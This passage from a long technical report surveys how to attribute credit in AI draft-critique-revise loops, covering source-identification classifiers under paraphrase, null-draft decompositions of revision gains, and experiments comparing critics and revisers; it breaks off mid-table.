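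Tripto and colleagues collected texts from seven sources: people and six language models. They had four programs paraphrase every text three times, each time starting from the previous version. Two of the paraphrasers, ChatGPT and PaLM2, were also among the sources. Several classifiers then predicted which source each text came from. The best on the original texts was a fine-tuned version of BERT, a small language model, with an average F1 score of 0.77. (F1 combines the share of a source's texts that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it picks that source, and 1 is perfect.) When the source of the original text counted as the correct answer, one ChatGPT paraphrase lowered the score to 0.33. The second and third rounds lowered it only to 0.31 and 0.29.

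They then counted the paraphraser, rather than the original author, as the correct answer. After one ChatGPT paraphrase, the score fell by only 6.9% on average, compared with 57.1% when the original author counted. On news articles, it fell from 0.72 to 0.65 when the paraphraser counted and from 0.72 to 0.26 when the original author did. The classifier could still recognise style, but it mostly recognised ChatGPT's, which was correct only when ChatGPT was treated as the author.

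Paraphrasing changed the style of the texts much more than their content. A simple classifier based on word frequencies started lower than BERT, at 0.61, but fell only to 0.35 after the ChatGPT paraphrase, probably because words tied to the subject survive rewriting. In a critique-and-revise loop, a style classifier will therefore tend to attribute a text to the reviser, even if every claim came from the generator. Tripto and colleagues conclude that who counts as the author depends on the purpose. They favor the first author where ideas matter most, as in questions of plagiarism, and the paraphraser where style matters most.

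The models in that study are several generations old, but a recent experiment found much the same. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Joss Armstrong (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of seven models had written a passage about financial risk. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. Armstrong then had other models rewrite the passages.

| Version of the passage | Correct model identified |
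|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% |
| Translated into another language and back | 96.7% |
| Paraphrased | 53.1% |
| Rewritten to hide its source | 46.9% |
| Rewritten in the style of company filings | 29.0% |

A neural classifier did even worse on the restyled passages, at 9.4%. Yet another classifier could still tell machine text from human text almost perfectly after every kind of rewriting. That ability is no help with a loop in which models play all the roles. (The human passages were also extracts and the machine ones summaries, so this part of the test may have been easy.)

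Adding a "don't know" option to the classifier only partly solved the problem. The classifier did not attribute most paraphrased passages to a single source, but it attributed 41% of the restyled passages to a single, incorrect source.

Armstrong's most encouraging result came from training a classifier on examples of the rewriting, which raised its accuracy on the same kinds of rewriting to more than 99%. When he left one kind out of the training and tested on it, accuracy averaged 95.7%, with a low of 83.4% for the restyled passages. So traces of the generator survive, but a classifier has to learn what they look like after a particular kind of rewriting. If the loop still runs, someone with old final texts and no drafts could generate new pairs of drafts and revisions and train a classifier on those. It would be unwise to trust that classifier if the reviser has changed.

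Other recent work gives a mixed picture of how well a classifier can name the model behind a text:

- Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, compare how likely a text is under a learned profile of each family of models. This was right 74% of the time when both the subject area and the version of the model were new, 9 percentage points better than the next best method.
- *Beyond Via* (2026) tried to identify which model had polished a scientific abstract, which is closer to identifying the reviser. Accuracy was around 80% to 90% with two candidates and about 60% with four.

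Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Actor*, try to identify the first author and the editor separately. Their method, RACE, treats the wording as evidence of the editor, and the structure of the argument (which parts elaborate, contrast with or explain others) as evidence of the first author. It sorts texts into four types: human, machine, human polished by a machine, and machine edited to seem human. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected an average of 83% of the texts of each type. On kinds of writing left out of its training, the average fell to 76% for scientific papers, 44% for news and 31% for creative writing. The approach is promising for loops because it doesn't assume that the last writer is the only one. But it relies on people and models organising arguments differently, and two models may not differ nearly as much. A reviser in a loop can also reorganise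 the argument, and Li and colleagues did not test longer series of edits.

Most research on detecting edits is about whether a model has edited human writing at all. Bao and colleagues' detector uses only the edited text and gives each word a score. A randomly chosen edited word scores higher than a randomly chosen unedited one 88.5% of the time. When models edited text that other models had written, the average score for a whole text rose further, by between 0.03 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that a second model can leave some detectable trace, but Bao and colleagues don't report whether the detector correctly identifies the words that the second model edited.

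A reviser's edits may not leave a consistent stylistic trace. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared texts that models wrote from scratch with human texts that models had edited. The generated texts had a more varied vocabulary and used their words more evenly than human writing. The edited texts were only slightly more varied and used their words less evenly, and their main difference was a smaller share of content words. One of the three editing models also left different traces from the other two. The study tested edits only to human texts, so the same traces may not stand out against a machine-written draft.

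If a person wrote the draft, the model may also get credit for all of it. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) found that detectors classified 46% of the human texts polished by LLaMA2-7B and 23% of those polished by DeepSeek-V3 as AI-generated, often after very small changes.

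## Measuring what the draft contributes to the revised answer

A strong reviser may improve on a draft by solving the problem from scratch. Comparing the wording of the draft and the revised answer won't reveal this, because the new solution will often contain sentences like those in the draft. To learn what the draft contributed, an operator has to run the same reviser without it.

### Four runs of the same question

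Ning and colleagues did this for two pairs of models. In pair 1, Gemini Flash Lite wrote the drafts and GPT-5-mini revised them. In pair 2, GPT-4o-mini wrote them and Gemini Flash revised them. The reviser was the stronger model in both pairs. Each question went through four conditions:

| Condition | Who answers | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | generator | the question |
| x2 | reviser | the question and the real draft |
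| x3 | reviser | the question |
| x4 | reviser | the question and a null draft |

Each symbol also stands for the share of correct answers in that condition, and is unrelated to the task x of earlier sections. Conditions x1 and x3 use the same prompt, an instruction to give an answer. Conditions x2 and x4 use an instruction to review the draft, identify errors and give a better answer, with no mention of who wrote the draft.

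For a multiple-choice question, the null draft contains two empty reasons and a letter picked effectively at random, using a hash of the question. For a programming problem, the null draft is an empty function or main program.

The gain from the second pass then splits into three parts:

x2 − x1 = (x3 − x1) + (x4 − x3) + (x2 − x4)

- Re-solving, x3 − x1, is how much better the reviser does than the generator on the question alone.
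- Scaffold, x4 − x3, is what the reviser gains from the request to review and from having something draft-shaped to work on.
- Content, x2 − x4, is what changes when the real draft replaces the null one.

The equation always holds, because x3 and x4 cancel out. Only the content effect concerns what the generator actually wrote.

### Two worked cases

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. LiveCodeBench has 1,054 competitive-programming problems, and Ning and colleagues graded the solutions by running them on public tests.

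| Correct answers | GPQA Diamond, pair 1 | LiveCodeBench, pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone, x1 | 122 | 300 |
| Real draft, x2 | 157 | 823 |
| Reviser alone, x3 | 151 | 454 |
| Null draft, x4 | 148 | 906 |
| Total gain | +35 (17.7 points) | +523 (49.6 points) |
| Re-solving | +29 (14.6 points) | +154 (14.6 points) |
| Scaffold | −3 (−1.5 points) | +452 (42.9 points) |
| Content | +9 (4.5 points) | −83 (−7.9 points) |

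On the science questions, the reviser would have got 29 of the 35 extra answers without any draft. The other large gain was on code, where the loop solved 523 more problems than the generator alone. The reviser would have solved 606 more than the generator if it had been given empty functions instead of drafts (x2 versus x4).

To test these differences, Ning and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions on which two conditions disagree. If b questions are right only in the first condition and c only in the second,

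χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For content on GPQA, 16 questions were right only with the real draft and 7 only with the null one, so χ² = 8² / 23 = 2.8 (p = 0.095). For content on LiveCodeBench, the counts were 44 and 127, so χ² = 82² / 171 = 39.3 (p < 0.001).

The GPQA result is too imprecise to show whether the drafts helped. With only 198 questions, a rough 95% interval for the content effect runs from −0.2 to +9.2 points, so the drafts may have contributed nothing or about half of the gain.

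### Strong drafts and weak revisers

Ning and colleagues also swapped the roles, so the stronger model wrote the draft and the weaker one revised it. They added a third benchmark, 451 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers expert knowledge in many fields. The figures below are percentage points, and an asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content | Re-solving, reversed | Scaffold, reversed | Content, reversed |
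|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, pair 1 | +14.6* | −1.5 | +4.5 | −14.6* | −5.1 | +14.6* |
| GPQA, pair 2 | +56.6* | +0.5 | −3.0 | −55.6* | −3.5 | +26.8* |
| HLE, pair 1 | +4.9* | +0.9 | +1.8 | −3.8 | −0.7 | +2.9 |
| HLE, pair 2 | +30.4* | −1.8 | −2.4 | −30.6* | −1.1 | +12.0* |
| LiveCodeBench, pair 1 | +10.5* | +25.9* | −3.1* | −7.3* | +9.2* | +3.2* |
| LiveCodeBench, pair 2 | +14.6* | +42.9* | −7.9* | −15.6* | −1.7 | +25.1* |

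With the roles reversed, the content effect is positive in all six cases and significant in all but HLE pair 1, where even the stronger model's drafts were right only 18% of the time. The table includes 12 tests of content, so one or two of the weaker results could be due to chance. Dividing the significance threshold by 12 corrects for this. Both harmful effects on code remain significant, and the only result that loses significance is the +3.2 in the reversed pair 1 (p = 0.027).

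A large content effect doesn't mean that the revision was worthwhile. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini got 68 questions right alone and 114 when it revised Gemini Flash's drafts, so the drafts helped it greatly. But 178 of those drafts were already right. Most of the credit for the revised answers goes to the generator, and the net loss of 64 correct answers is due to the reviser.

When the same model generates and revises, re-solving should contribute nothing apart from sampling noise, so any gain comes from the scaffold and the content. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), five models revised their own answers. Their accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics barely changed. When they revised their guesses of the ratings that accompanied film reviews, squared error rose for all five, by 5% to 29%. People who revised their answers under the same rules, also without outside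 information, improved on every task. The paper's argument that revision without outside information can't bring a model closer to the truth therefore can't be the full explanation. The experiment also had no null draft, so it doesn't show whether the models' errors grew because they saw their old ratings or simply because they were asked to reconsider.

### Why weak code drafts anchor the reviser

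Ning and colleagues hypothesize that the two kinds of task differ because a draft program constrains the reviser more than a multiple-choice draft does, an effect they call anchoring. A multiple-choice draft contains a short argument for one of a few answers, and a strong reviser can discard it and start again. A draft program already fixes the function signatures, input handling and overall structure, and its later lines depend on earlier ones. The reviser then edits within a structure it would not have produced itself. In one of their examples, the reviser kept the draft's fragile input handling, although it could in principle have solved the problem alone.

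If anchoring is the cause, the harm should come from wrong drafts. We can check this using their counts of right and wrong answers for each question. Each entry below is the net number of answers gained or lost with the real draft compared with the null draft.

| | Draft wrong | Draft right |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, pair 1 | +6 of 76 | +3 of 122 |
| GPQA, pair 2 | −6 of 132 | 0 of 66 |
| HLE, pair 1 | −1 of 394 | +9 of 57 |
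| HLE, pair 2 | −16 of 400 | +5 of 51 |
| LiveCodeBench, pair 1 | −35 of 521 | +2 of 533 |
| LiveCodeBench, pair 2 | −81 of 754 | −2 of 300 |

On code, practically all the harm comes from wrong drafts. Right drafts didn't help, because the reviser could solve nearly all of those problems starting from the empty function (298 of the 300 in pair 2).

For pair 1, the content effect on LiveCodeBench was −0.6 points on easy problems, −3.4 on medium ones and −5.1 on hard ones. Ning and colleagues suggest that the harm grows because drafts for harder problems have deeper structural flaws. But drafts for harder problems are also wrong more often (31% on easy, 53% on medium and 63% on hard). If wrong drafts did the same average harm at every difficulty level, the effects would be about −2.1, −3.6 and −4.2. The higher share of wrong drafts could therefore account for about half of the trend, and deeper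 flaws in each draft may explain the rest.

Two other studies of code suggest the same thing, though both have possible confounds. Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, gave three GPT-5 models incorrect programs that people had submitted to a programming contest site. The models solved more problems when they wrote a program from scratch than when they fixed the submitted one, even when it was close to working. However, the prompt included an instruction to change as few lines as possible, which may explain some of the shortfall. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved 46.5% of programming tasks from scratch but repaired only 17% to 20% of faulty programs written by two smaller models. When given traces from unit tests, it repaired 45% to 50%. Faulty programs tend to come from problems that models find hard, which may account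 for part of the gap.

The claim that multiple-choice drafts don't anchor the revised answer is less secure. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models a wrong draft solution, told them to check it, and asked for a new answer. On 132 GPQA Diamond questions, one wrong draft lowered the accuracy of all eight models tested. Qwen3-32B fell from 58% to 34%, and GPT-OSS-120B from 58% to 36%. Telling models that the draft was wrong did not generally restore their accuracy.

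The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Cheng and colleagues used only wrong drafts, kept only questions that good models sometimes fail, and took the drafts from models about as capable as the revisers. Ning and colleagues' multiple-choice drafts consisted of two short reasons from a weaker model. Wrong drafts also affected commercial models less in Cheng and colleagues' tests, but those models were tested only on competition mathematics. GPT-5 lost about 6 points on one such set and less than 1 on another. So a plausible draft can probably anchor a reviser on any kind of task, and a strong reviser given a weak multiple-choice draft is a favourable case.

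*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to comparing x2 with x4. It kept the prompt fixed and replaced the upstream model's reasoning and answer with "N/A" or a similar placeholder. Across five revisers and five benchmarks, when the reviser had its own evidence, the drafts changed average accuracy by −0.6 points, with an interval from −4.1 to +3.3. As in Ning and colleagues' multiple-choice results, the average was near zero, but there were effects in both directions. The drafts overrode 11% of the answers that the reviser would otherwise have got right, and the highest rate for any combination of reviser and benchmark was 32%.

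Gong and colleagues then checked which wrong answer the reviser gave, and in 77 of 82 such cases (94%) it was the one in the draft. This is unusually good evidence for attribution because it traces a particular error in the final text to the draft rather than to general confusion. They also changed only the stated conclusion of some correct drafts. On two question-answering benchmarks, this significantly misled two of the three revisers, in 11% to 25% of cases. On database queries, it changed 1 answer in 113, which fits the idea that code anchors the reviser through its structure more than its stated conclusion.

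### How far the three parts can be trusted

The order of comparison matters. Ning and colleagues change the model first and then add the review prompt and the null draft. One could equally use the reverse order, which requires the generator's score with a null draft. The role-reversed runs include these scores, which are 647 for Gemini Flash Lite and 279 for GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench, and 114 for Gemini Flash Lite on GPQA.

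| | Re-solving, model changed first | Re-solving, model changed second | Scaffold, model changed first | Scaffold, model changed second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, pair 1 | +14.6 | +17.2 | −1.5 | −4.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, pair 1 | +10.5 | +25.6 | +25.9 | +10.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, pair 2 | +14.6 | +59.5 | +42.9 | −2.0 |

For code, the new order overturns the conclusion that the scaffold drives the gain. In pair 1 the two parts almost exactly swap values, and in pair 2 the scaffold effect disappears. The empty function helps Gemini Flash enormously and GPT-4o-mini not at all, so the gain comes from the combination of model and scaffold, and which of them it is attributed to depends on the order. Shapley values average over the possible orders to give a single figure, but they can't remove this interaction. The content effect is the same in both columns because it comes last each time. Moving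 it earlier would require a run in which the generator revises its own draft, which the study doesn't include.

**Some of the scaffold effect may be format repair.** Oddly, an empty function doubled Gemini Flash's score. Even more oddly, when answering directly, Gemini Flash failed 102 problems that GPT-4o-mini solved with the same prompt and that Gemini Flash itself solved when given either draft. It may have found the algorithms for these problems but failed to produce programs that run. Ning and colleagues suggest that the scaffold helps the reviser finish the program's outer structure and handle input and output properly.

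Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, offer a rival decomposition for this problem. They split the gain from a second pass by whether the grading program could read the answers:

total gain = change among readable answers + answers recovered − answers lost

A correct answer is recovered if it became readable only in the revision, and lost if the revision made it unreadable. In 12 model-task combinations where many first answers were unreadable, these format effects outweighed the change among readable answers. In five tests of two much larger models, the change among readable answers was exactly zero, although total gains reached 27.5 points. Chen and colleagues did not study code or null drafts, but an operator can apply the same check to x3 by counting the programs that crash before producing any output.

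**A null draft is itself an input.** Ning and colleagues' multiple-choice version contains a letter, which will be right about a quarter of the time if there are four options. The null drafts are also labelled as empty. The multiple-choice version includes a statement that it "does not address the current question", and the code version is described as a placeholder. These labels probably encourage the reviser to start afresh, whereas a bad real draft carries no such warning. The content effect therefore measures the difference between revising a draft that looks serious and revising one marked as empty. The empty functions also kept the function name from the problem, but this seems to matter little, since removing it lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in both pairs and neither drop was significant.

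Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, used null inputs that are not obviously null. One was the same question with its answer options rotated by one place, and the other was a message written for a different question. They then matched the null inputs to the real messages by how often each changed the answer. Under one form of this matching, real text messages gained significantly more than the null inputs in five of seven tests. When they also matched how many changes fell on right and on wrong answers, the number of significant tests dropped to two. They also found that almost any change to the input corrects some answers and makes others wrong. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the draft with all 16 GPQA questions that were answered correctly only with the real draft.

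**Sampling noise is hard to judge.** Ning and colleagues left temperature and the other sampling settings at the providers' defaults, which a provider can change without notice. The role-reversed runs give a rough idea of the noise because, with them included, each model answered every question directly two times. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5-mini solved 644 problems in one run and 627 in the other, a difference of 1.6 points with nothing changed. The content effect of −3.1 points for pair 1 is only about twice that size, while the effect of −7.9 points for pair 2 is about five times that size.

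The reviser judged and rewrote the draft in a single call, and on code it returned only the finished program. A negative content effect could therefore mean either that it misjudged the draft or that it found the fault but repaired it badly. Telling these apart requires a separate written critique.

### Building a null draft for prose

Most prose can't be scored as right or wrong the way multiple-choice answers and programs can. The simplest substitute is to count how often one claim appears. Suppose a draft about getting a dog says that dogs need company, and the revision repeats this word for word. The operator runs the reviser 100 times in each condition and finds the claim in 55 answers to the question alone, 60 revisions of a null draft and 95 revisions of the real draft. The content effect is 35 points, give or take about 11. The draft made the claim much more likely, but the reviser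 would have included it more often than not without the draft.

There are several ways to write the null draft, and each has a drawback:

| Null draft | What it preserves | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| "N/A" | the prompt | has no length or layout, so the reviser may simply answer the question |
| Empty sentences in the layout of the real draft | length and layout | looks like a bad draft, and the reviser may imitate its vagueness |
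| A draft for another question by the same generator | length, style and quality | brings in content of its own |
| The real draft without one claim | nearly everything | tests only that claim, which the other sentences may imply |

The last of these is the best choice for tracing a single passage, and the second is probably the best for a whole text. Trying at least two is sensible, since a content effect that changes sign with the choice of null draft provides little information about the generator.

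A deeper problem is that form and content are hard to separate in prose. An empty function leaves the algorithm open, but an outline with the headings "benefits" and "risks" already determines what the answer will discuss. Even a filler sentence like "there are several factors to weigh before making this decision" commits the reviser to a balanced answer, when the real draft may have begun with a plain no. Any such content left in the null draft counts as scaffold, so the content effect will understate the generator's contribution.

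If the loop has a separate critic, the operator must also choose which critique to give the reviser with the null draft. A critic that reads the null draft will report that the text is empty, which in effect tells the reviser to start from scratch. A critique reused from the real draft may quote or summarise that draft and so reintroduce its content. Either choice is acceptable, but they measure different things, so the operator should report which one was used.

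When no null draft is convincing, an operator can swap real drafts between revisers. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, using 240 writing tasks that set an exact word count and some required phrases. As the reviser, Llama 3.1 8B met the requirements in 76% to 85% of cases, whichever of four models had written the draft. Three other models met them in only 13% to 34% of cases when revising Llama's drafts. The choice of reviser mattered far more than the choice of draft. But the score measured only length and required phrases, so a draft could have supplied every idea in the final paragraph without raising it. A swap also can't show what the reviser would have written without a draft, because it only compares one draft with another.

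## Separating the critique from the rewriting that carries it out

An advising critic may not write a single word of the final text, so comparing wordings won't reveal how much it contributed. When a revision improves on the draft, the critic may have found the right problem, or the reviser may have made the same improvements unprompted. To tell these apart, an operator has to keep the draft fixed and change one other part of the loop at a time:

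| What changes | What stays fixed | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Critique or no critique | draft, reviser | the whole effect of the critique |
| Real critique or a generic or mismatched one | draft, reviser | the effect of what the critique says about this draft |
| Critic | draft, reviser | the effect of choosing one critic over another |
| Reviser | draft, critique | the effect of choosing one reviser over another |

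### Revising without a critique

Direct revision, in which a model rewrites without a critique, is the natural baseline, and early critique-based revision did not easily beat it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained each model to summarise one aspect of a passage, criticise summaries, and rewrite them with or without a critique. Revisions based on a critique beat direct revisions only when the model wrote several critiques, scored each for helpfulness and used the best one to revise. This takes extra computation, and when the model used a similar amount to write eight direct revisions and keep the best, direct revision appeared stronger, although the results were noisy.

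Direct revision selects a finished text, while the other method selects a critique before the reviser has acted on it. Some of direct revision's advantage may therefore come from selecting later rather than from any weakness in the critiques. In both methods, the scoring call also contributes to the gain, and an operator who credits the whole gain to "the critic" or "the reviser" overlooks it.

Model size mattered in opposite ways in two 2022 studies. Saunders and colleagues found that revision had little or no effect for their smaller models, with or without a critique. In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues found that critiques improved harmlessness for smaller models but made little difference for large ones.

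The wording of the instructions may explain why critiques helped the large models so little. In the earlier wifi example, the critique request is to identify how the reply is harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal, and the revision request is to remove any such content. A reviser without a critique therefore still receives the principle and only has to work out how it applies to the reply, which a large model can probably do on its own.

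When Bai and colleagues read samples from their largest model, they found that the critiques often contained inaccurate or overstated points, yet the revisions were generally more harmless than the drafts. They kept the critiques partly because written criticism might make the model's reasoning more transparent. But if the model would have written much the same revision without the critique, the critique is a poor guide to why the text changed. Before citing a critique as the reason for an edit, an auditor should check whether the model makes the same edit without it.

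A recent experiment with web pages illustrates a different problem with this baseline. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, trained one 9-billion-parameter model to generate, criticise and revise pages, and trained another copy to generate and revise without a critic. Both benchmarks test whether the pages work:

| Page | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
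| Draft, trained without a critic | 35.6 | 22.6 |
| Revision, trained without a critic | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Draft, trained with a critic | 39.1 | 34.2 |
| Revision, trained with a critic | 41.5 | 38.9 |

Meng and colleagues conclude that learned critique adds value beyond a second pass. The final pages from the loop with a critic scored 1.5 and 12.2 points higher than those from the loop without one, but its drafts were already ahead by 3.5 and 11.6 points before the critic had read them. Revision added 2.4 and 4.7 points with a critique, and 4.4 and 4.1 points without one. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training a shared model to criticise, which also made it a better generator. The critiques of these pages may still have helped, since a better draft leaves less to fix. Testing this would require giving the same trained reviser the same draft with and without a critique.

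### Giving the reviser the wrong critique

A critique does more than convey its content. It also signals that something is wrong with the draft, which may be enough to make the reviser try harder. Madaan and colleagues controlled for this in their 2023 Self-Refine paper by replacing specific feedback with generic feedback. For a slow program, specific feedback might point to a repeated calculation inside a loop, while generic feedback would only ask for a more efficient program. They also tried revising with no feedback. The scores below use each task's own measure:

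| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific feedback beat no feedback by 8.4 points on acronyms, but generic feedback alone accounted for 6.0 of them. Generic feedback also accounted for 31.2 of the 43.2 points gained on reviews and 1.2 of the 2.7 gained on code. On acronyms and reviews, then, most of the critique's apparent contribution did not depend on its comments about the particular draft.

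The zero for reviews may mean that the reviser was missing part of the task, since a reviser that only lacked good advice should still succeed occasionally. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a similar problem in another Self-Refine experiment, where the model had to write a text using a list of 20 to 30 concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly require it to use all of them, but the feedback prompt asked which ones were missing. When Huang, Chen and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt, a single call covered 81.8% of the concepts, compared with 67.0% for the original loop. Running the loop on these better drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

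The critic had looked useful because the person who wrote its prompt had included information that was missing from the generator's prompt. Before crediting a critic, an operator should therefore compare the two prompts and copy any requirement that appears only in the critic's prompt into the generator's.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete set of controls. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, wrote the drafts and revisions for WritingBench, a set of writing tasks. The critic was another copy of the model, trained to give useful feedback. The drafts averaged 72.33 out of 100.

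| Feedback given to the reviser | Score of the revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.30 | +0.97 |
| Generic, the same for every draft | 73.34 | +1.01 |
| The trained critic's comments on a different draft | 72.88 | +0.55 |
| The trained critic's comments on this draft | 75.11 | +2.78 |

The reviser would have made about a third of the total gain (0.97 of 2.78 points) without a critique. The other 1.81 points depend on the critique, and nearly all of that depends on its specific content, because generic feedback was barely better than none.

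The mismatched critique did worse than no critique, probably because the reviser tried to fix problems that the draft didn't have. It is therefore a poor choice as the only baseline, since comparing against it would put the real critique's contribution at 2.23 points instead of 1.81. Null drafts have the same weakness.

The same subtraction greatly reduces the gain that can be credited to weaker critics. Comments from gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model without this training, led to a gain of 1.49 points. Only 0.52 of those points exceed what the reviser achieved by itself, so nearly two thirds of the gain did not come from the critic.

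### Changing the critic or the reviser

In a separate experiment on 1,000 writing tasks, Kim and colleagues replaced a smaller critic with a larger one, keeping the draft and reviser the same, and then replaced a smaller reviser with a larger one, keeping the draft and critique the same. The table shows how much each change raised or lowered three scores on a 10-point scale. "Quality" is a judge model's rating of the critique alone, and "gain" is the improvement from draft to revision.

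| What changed | Quality of the critique | Adherence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 8B to 32B, Qwen3-4B revising | +0.165 | −0.169 | +0.060 |
| Critic 8B to 32B, Qwen3-8B revising | +0.132 | −0.223 | +0.094 |
| Critic 8B to 32B, Qwen3-32B revising | +0.102 | +0.014 | +0.017 |
| Critic 8B to 70B, Llama-3.2-3B revising | +0.320 | +0.039 | +0.134 |
| Critic 8B to 70B, Llama-3.1-8B revising | +0.331 | +0.005 | +0.146 |
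| Reviser Qwen3 4B to 32B | same critique | +1.296 | +0.375 |
| Reviser Qwen3 8B to 32B | same critique | +1.001 | +0.314 |
| Reviser Llama 3B to 70B | same critique | +1.759 | +0.561 |
| Reviser Llama 8B to 70B | same critique | +1.094 | +0.322 |

The judge rated the larger critics' comments higher every time, but the revisions improved by only 0.09 points on average. Larger revisers improved them by 0.39. Some of this difference is due to the sizes compared, but a larger reviser still helped more than a larger critic when both changes were between the same two sizes. In the Qwen family, going from 8B to 32B raised scores by 0.094 points for the critic and 0.314 for the reviser. In the Llama family, going from 8B to 70B raised them by 0.146 and 0.322.

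A better-rated critique may not help if it requires more than the reviser can do. Kim and colleagues give the example of a martial-arts story in which calligraphy had to shape the plot. The 8B critique listed a few separate changes, such as adding a former rival, and the 8B reviser made most of them. The 32B critique outlined a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue. It was rated higher for quality (9.00 against 8.33), but the same reviser adopted only isolated pieces of it, and adherence fell from 8.75 to 3.50. Kim and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the effect, so it isn't evidence of how common the effect is.

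In another example from the paper, about a report on quantum computing, the larger critic asked for named recent studies. The reviser added references, but its citation claims were weakly grounded, according to the paper. The reviser produced this content, though it did so in response to the critic's request.

The reviser swaps don't quite prove that larger revisers make better use of a critique. A larger reviser would probably also write a better revision without one, and this experiment didn't include that condition. Suppose, with invented scores, that it had:

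| | No critique | With the critique | Effect of the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reviser | 72 | 75 | +3 |
| Large reviser, case A | 78 | 81 | +3 |
| Large reviser, case B | 75 | 81 | +6 |

In both cases the large reviser scores 6 points more than the small one when given the same critique. In case A the critique raises both revisers' scores by the same amount, so the whole difference comes from the reviser's own ability. In case B the critique raises the large reviser's score by twice as much as the small one's. To find out which case applies, an operator has to run both revisers with and without the critique.

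### Measuring adherence

The adherence scores are evidence for something like case B. Kim and colleagues measured adherence by giving a judge model the task, the draft, the critique and the revision. They asked it whether the revision dealt with the main requests, whether it did so completely, whether the reviser understood them correctly, and whether the changes were real or only cosmetic. Larger revisers scored at least one point higher.

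A reviser might make some of the requested changes even without the critique. One check is to have it revise without seeing the critique and count how often the requested changes still appear. If a change appears in 80 of 100 revisions with the critique and in 30 of 100 without it, the critique raised the rate by 50 points, so reporting an adherence of 80% would overstate its influence. Larger revisers may well make more of the requested changes without the critique, and then part of their lead in adherence would come from independent agreement with the critic.

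Kim and colleagues also built adherence into a reward for training critics. They call it TAISCORE, short for Targeted Actionable Improvement Score. A judge model reads the whole sequence from task to revision and gives four diagnostic scores from 1 to 10:

- **Critique quality.** Whether the critique is true of the draft, specific, important and possible to act on.
- **Adherence.** Whether the revision follows the critique.
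- **Targeted gain.** Whether the revision is better than the draft on the point that the critique raised.
- **Faithfulness.** Whether the critique and the revision stick to the user's request.

The judge then gives a final score, also from 1 to 10, and only this score trains the critic. The judge writes the four diagnostic scores first so that they inform the final one, but the final score isn't an average or any other fixed combination of them. The judge is also instructed to mark a critique down if the revision improved for unrelated reasons.

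The four scores are more useful for attribution than the final one. Low adherence to a high-quality critique suggests that the reviser ignored it or couldn't carry it out, while high adherence to a low-quality critique suggests that the reviser followed poor advice. If adherence is low but the revision is clearly better than the draft, the reviser probably deserves the credit.

These are still judgements about a single run. The judge can't see what the reviser would have written without the critique, so it has to guess whether an improvement was "unrelated". The training procedure compensates for this to some extent. The critic writes four critiques of the same draft, the same reviser acts on each of them, and the training compares the results:

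A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here r_i is the final score for critique i, and A_i determines whether training makes such critiques more or less likely. Scores of 6, 6, 7 and 9 have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of about 1.22, so the values of A are −0.82, −0.82, 0 and +1.63. If the reviser's ability had added one point to all four scores, A would be the same. The comparison removes whatever the four runs have in common, but it can't remove the effect of luck on each run when there is only one revision per critique.

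The scores may also reflect the preferences of one judge model. When a second judge model from a different company rescored 800 of the revisions, the two agreed on which critique was better in 77.9% of the pairs that neither scored as a tie. That is reasonable agreement, but more than a fifth of those comparisons depended on the choice of judge.

In the experiment with direct revision as a baseline, the critic trained with TAISCORE led to a gain of 2.78 points. The gain was 2.11 points with a critic rewarded only for better revisions and 1.90 with one rewarded only for good-looking critiques. Kim and colleagues also trained three critics, each to advise a different reviser, and used all three to produce training examples for Qwen3-8B. The critic trained for Qwen3-8B improved that model by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for the critic trained for Qwen3-4B and 2.29 for the one trained for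 a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. A critic's contribution therefore depends partly on which reviser it learned to advise.

### When the critic knows the marking scheme

A model that revises well can appear to revise badly when it works from a weak critique. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no requirements, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. The models had up to five attempts. In one condition they revised without feedback, and in another they were told after each attempt which requirements they had failed.

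| Model | First answer | Fifth answer, no feedback | Fifth answer, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |
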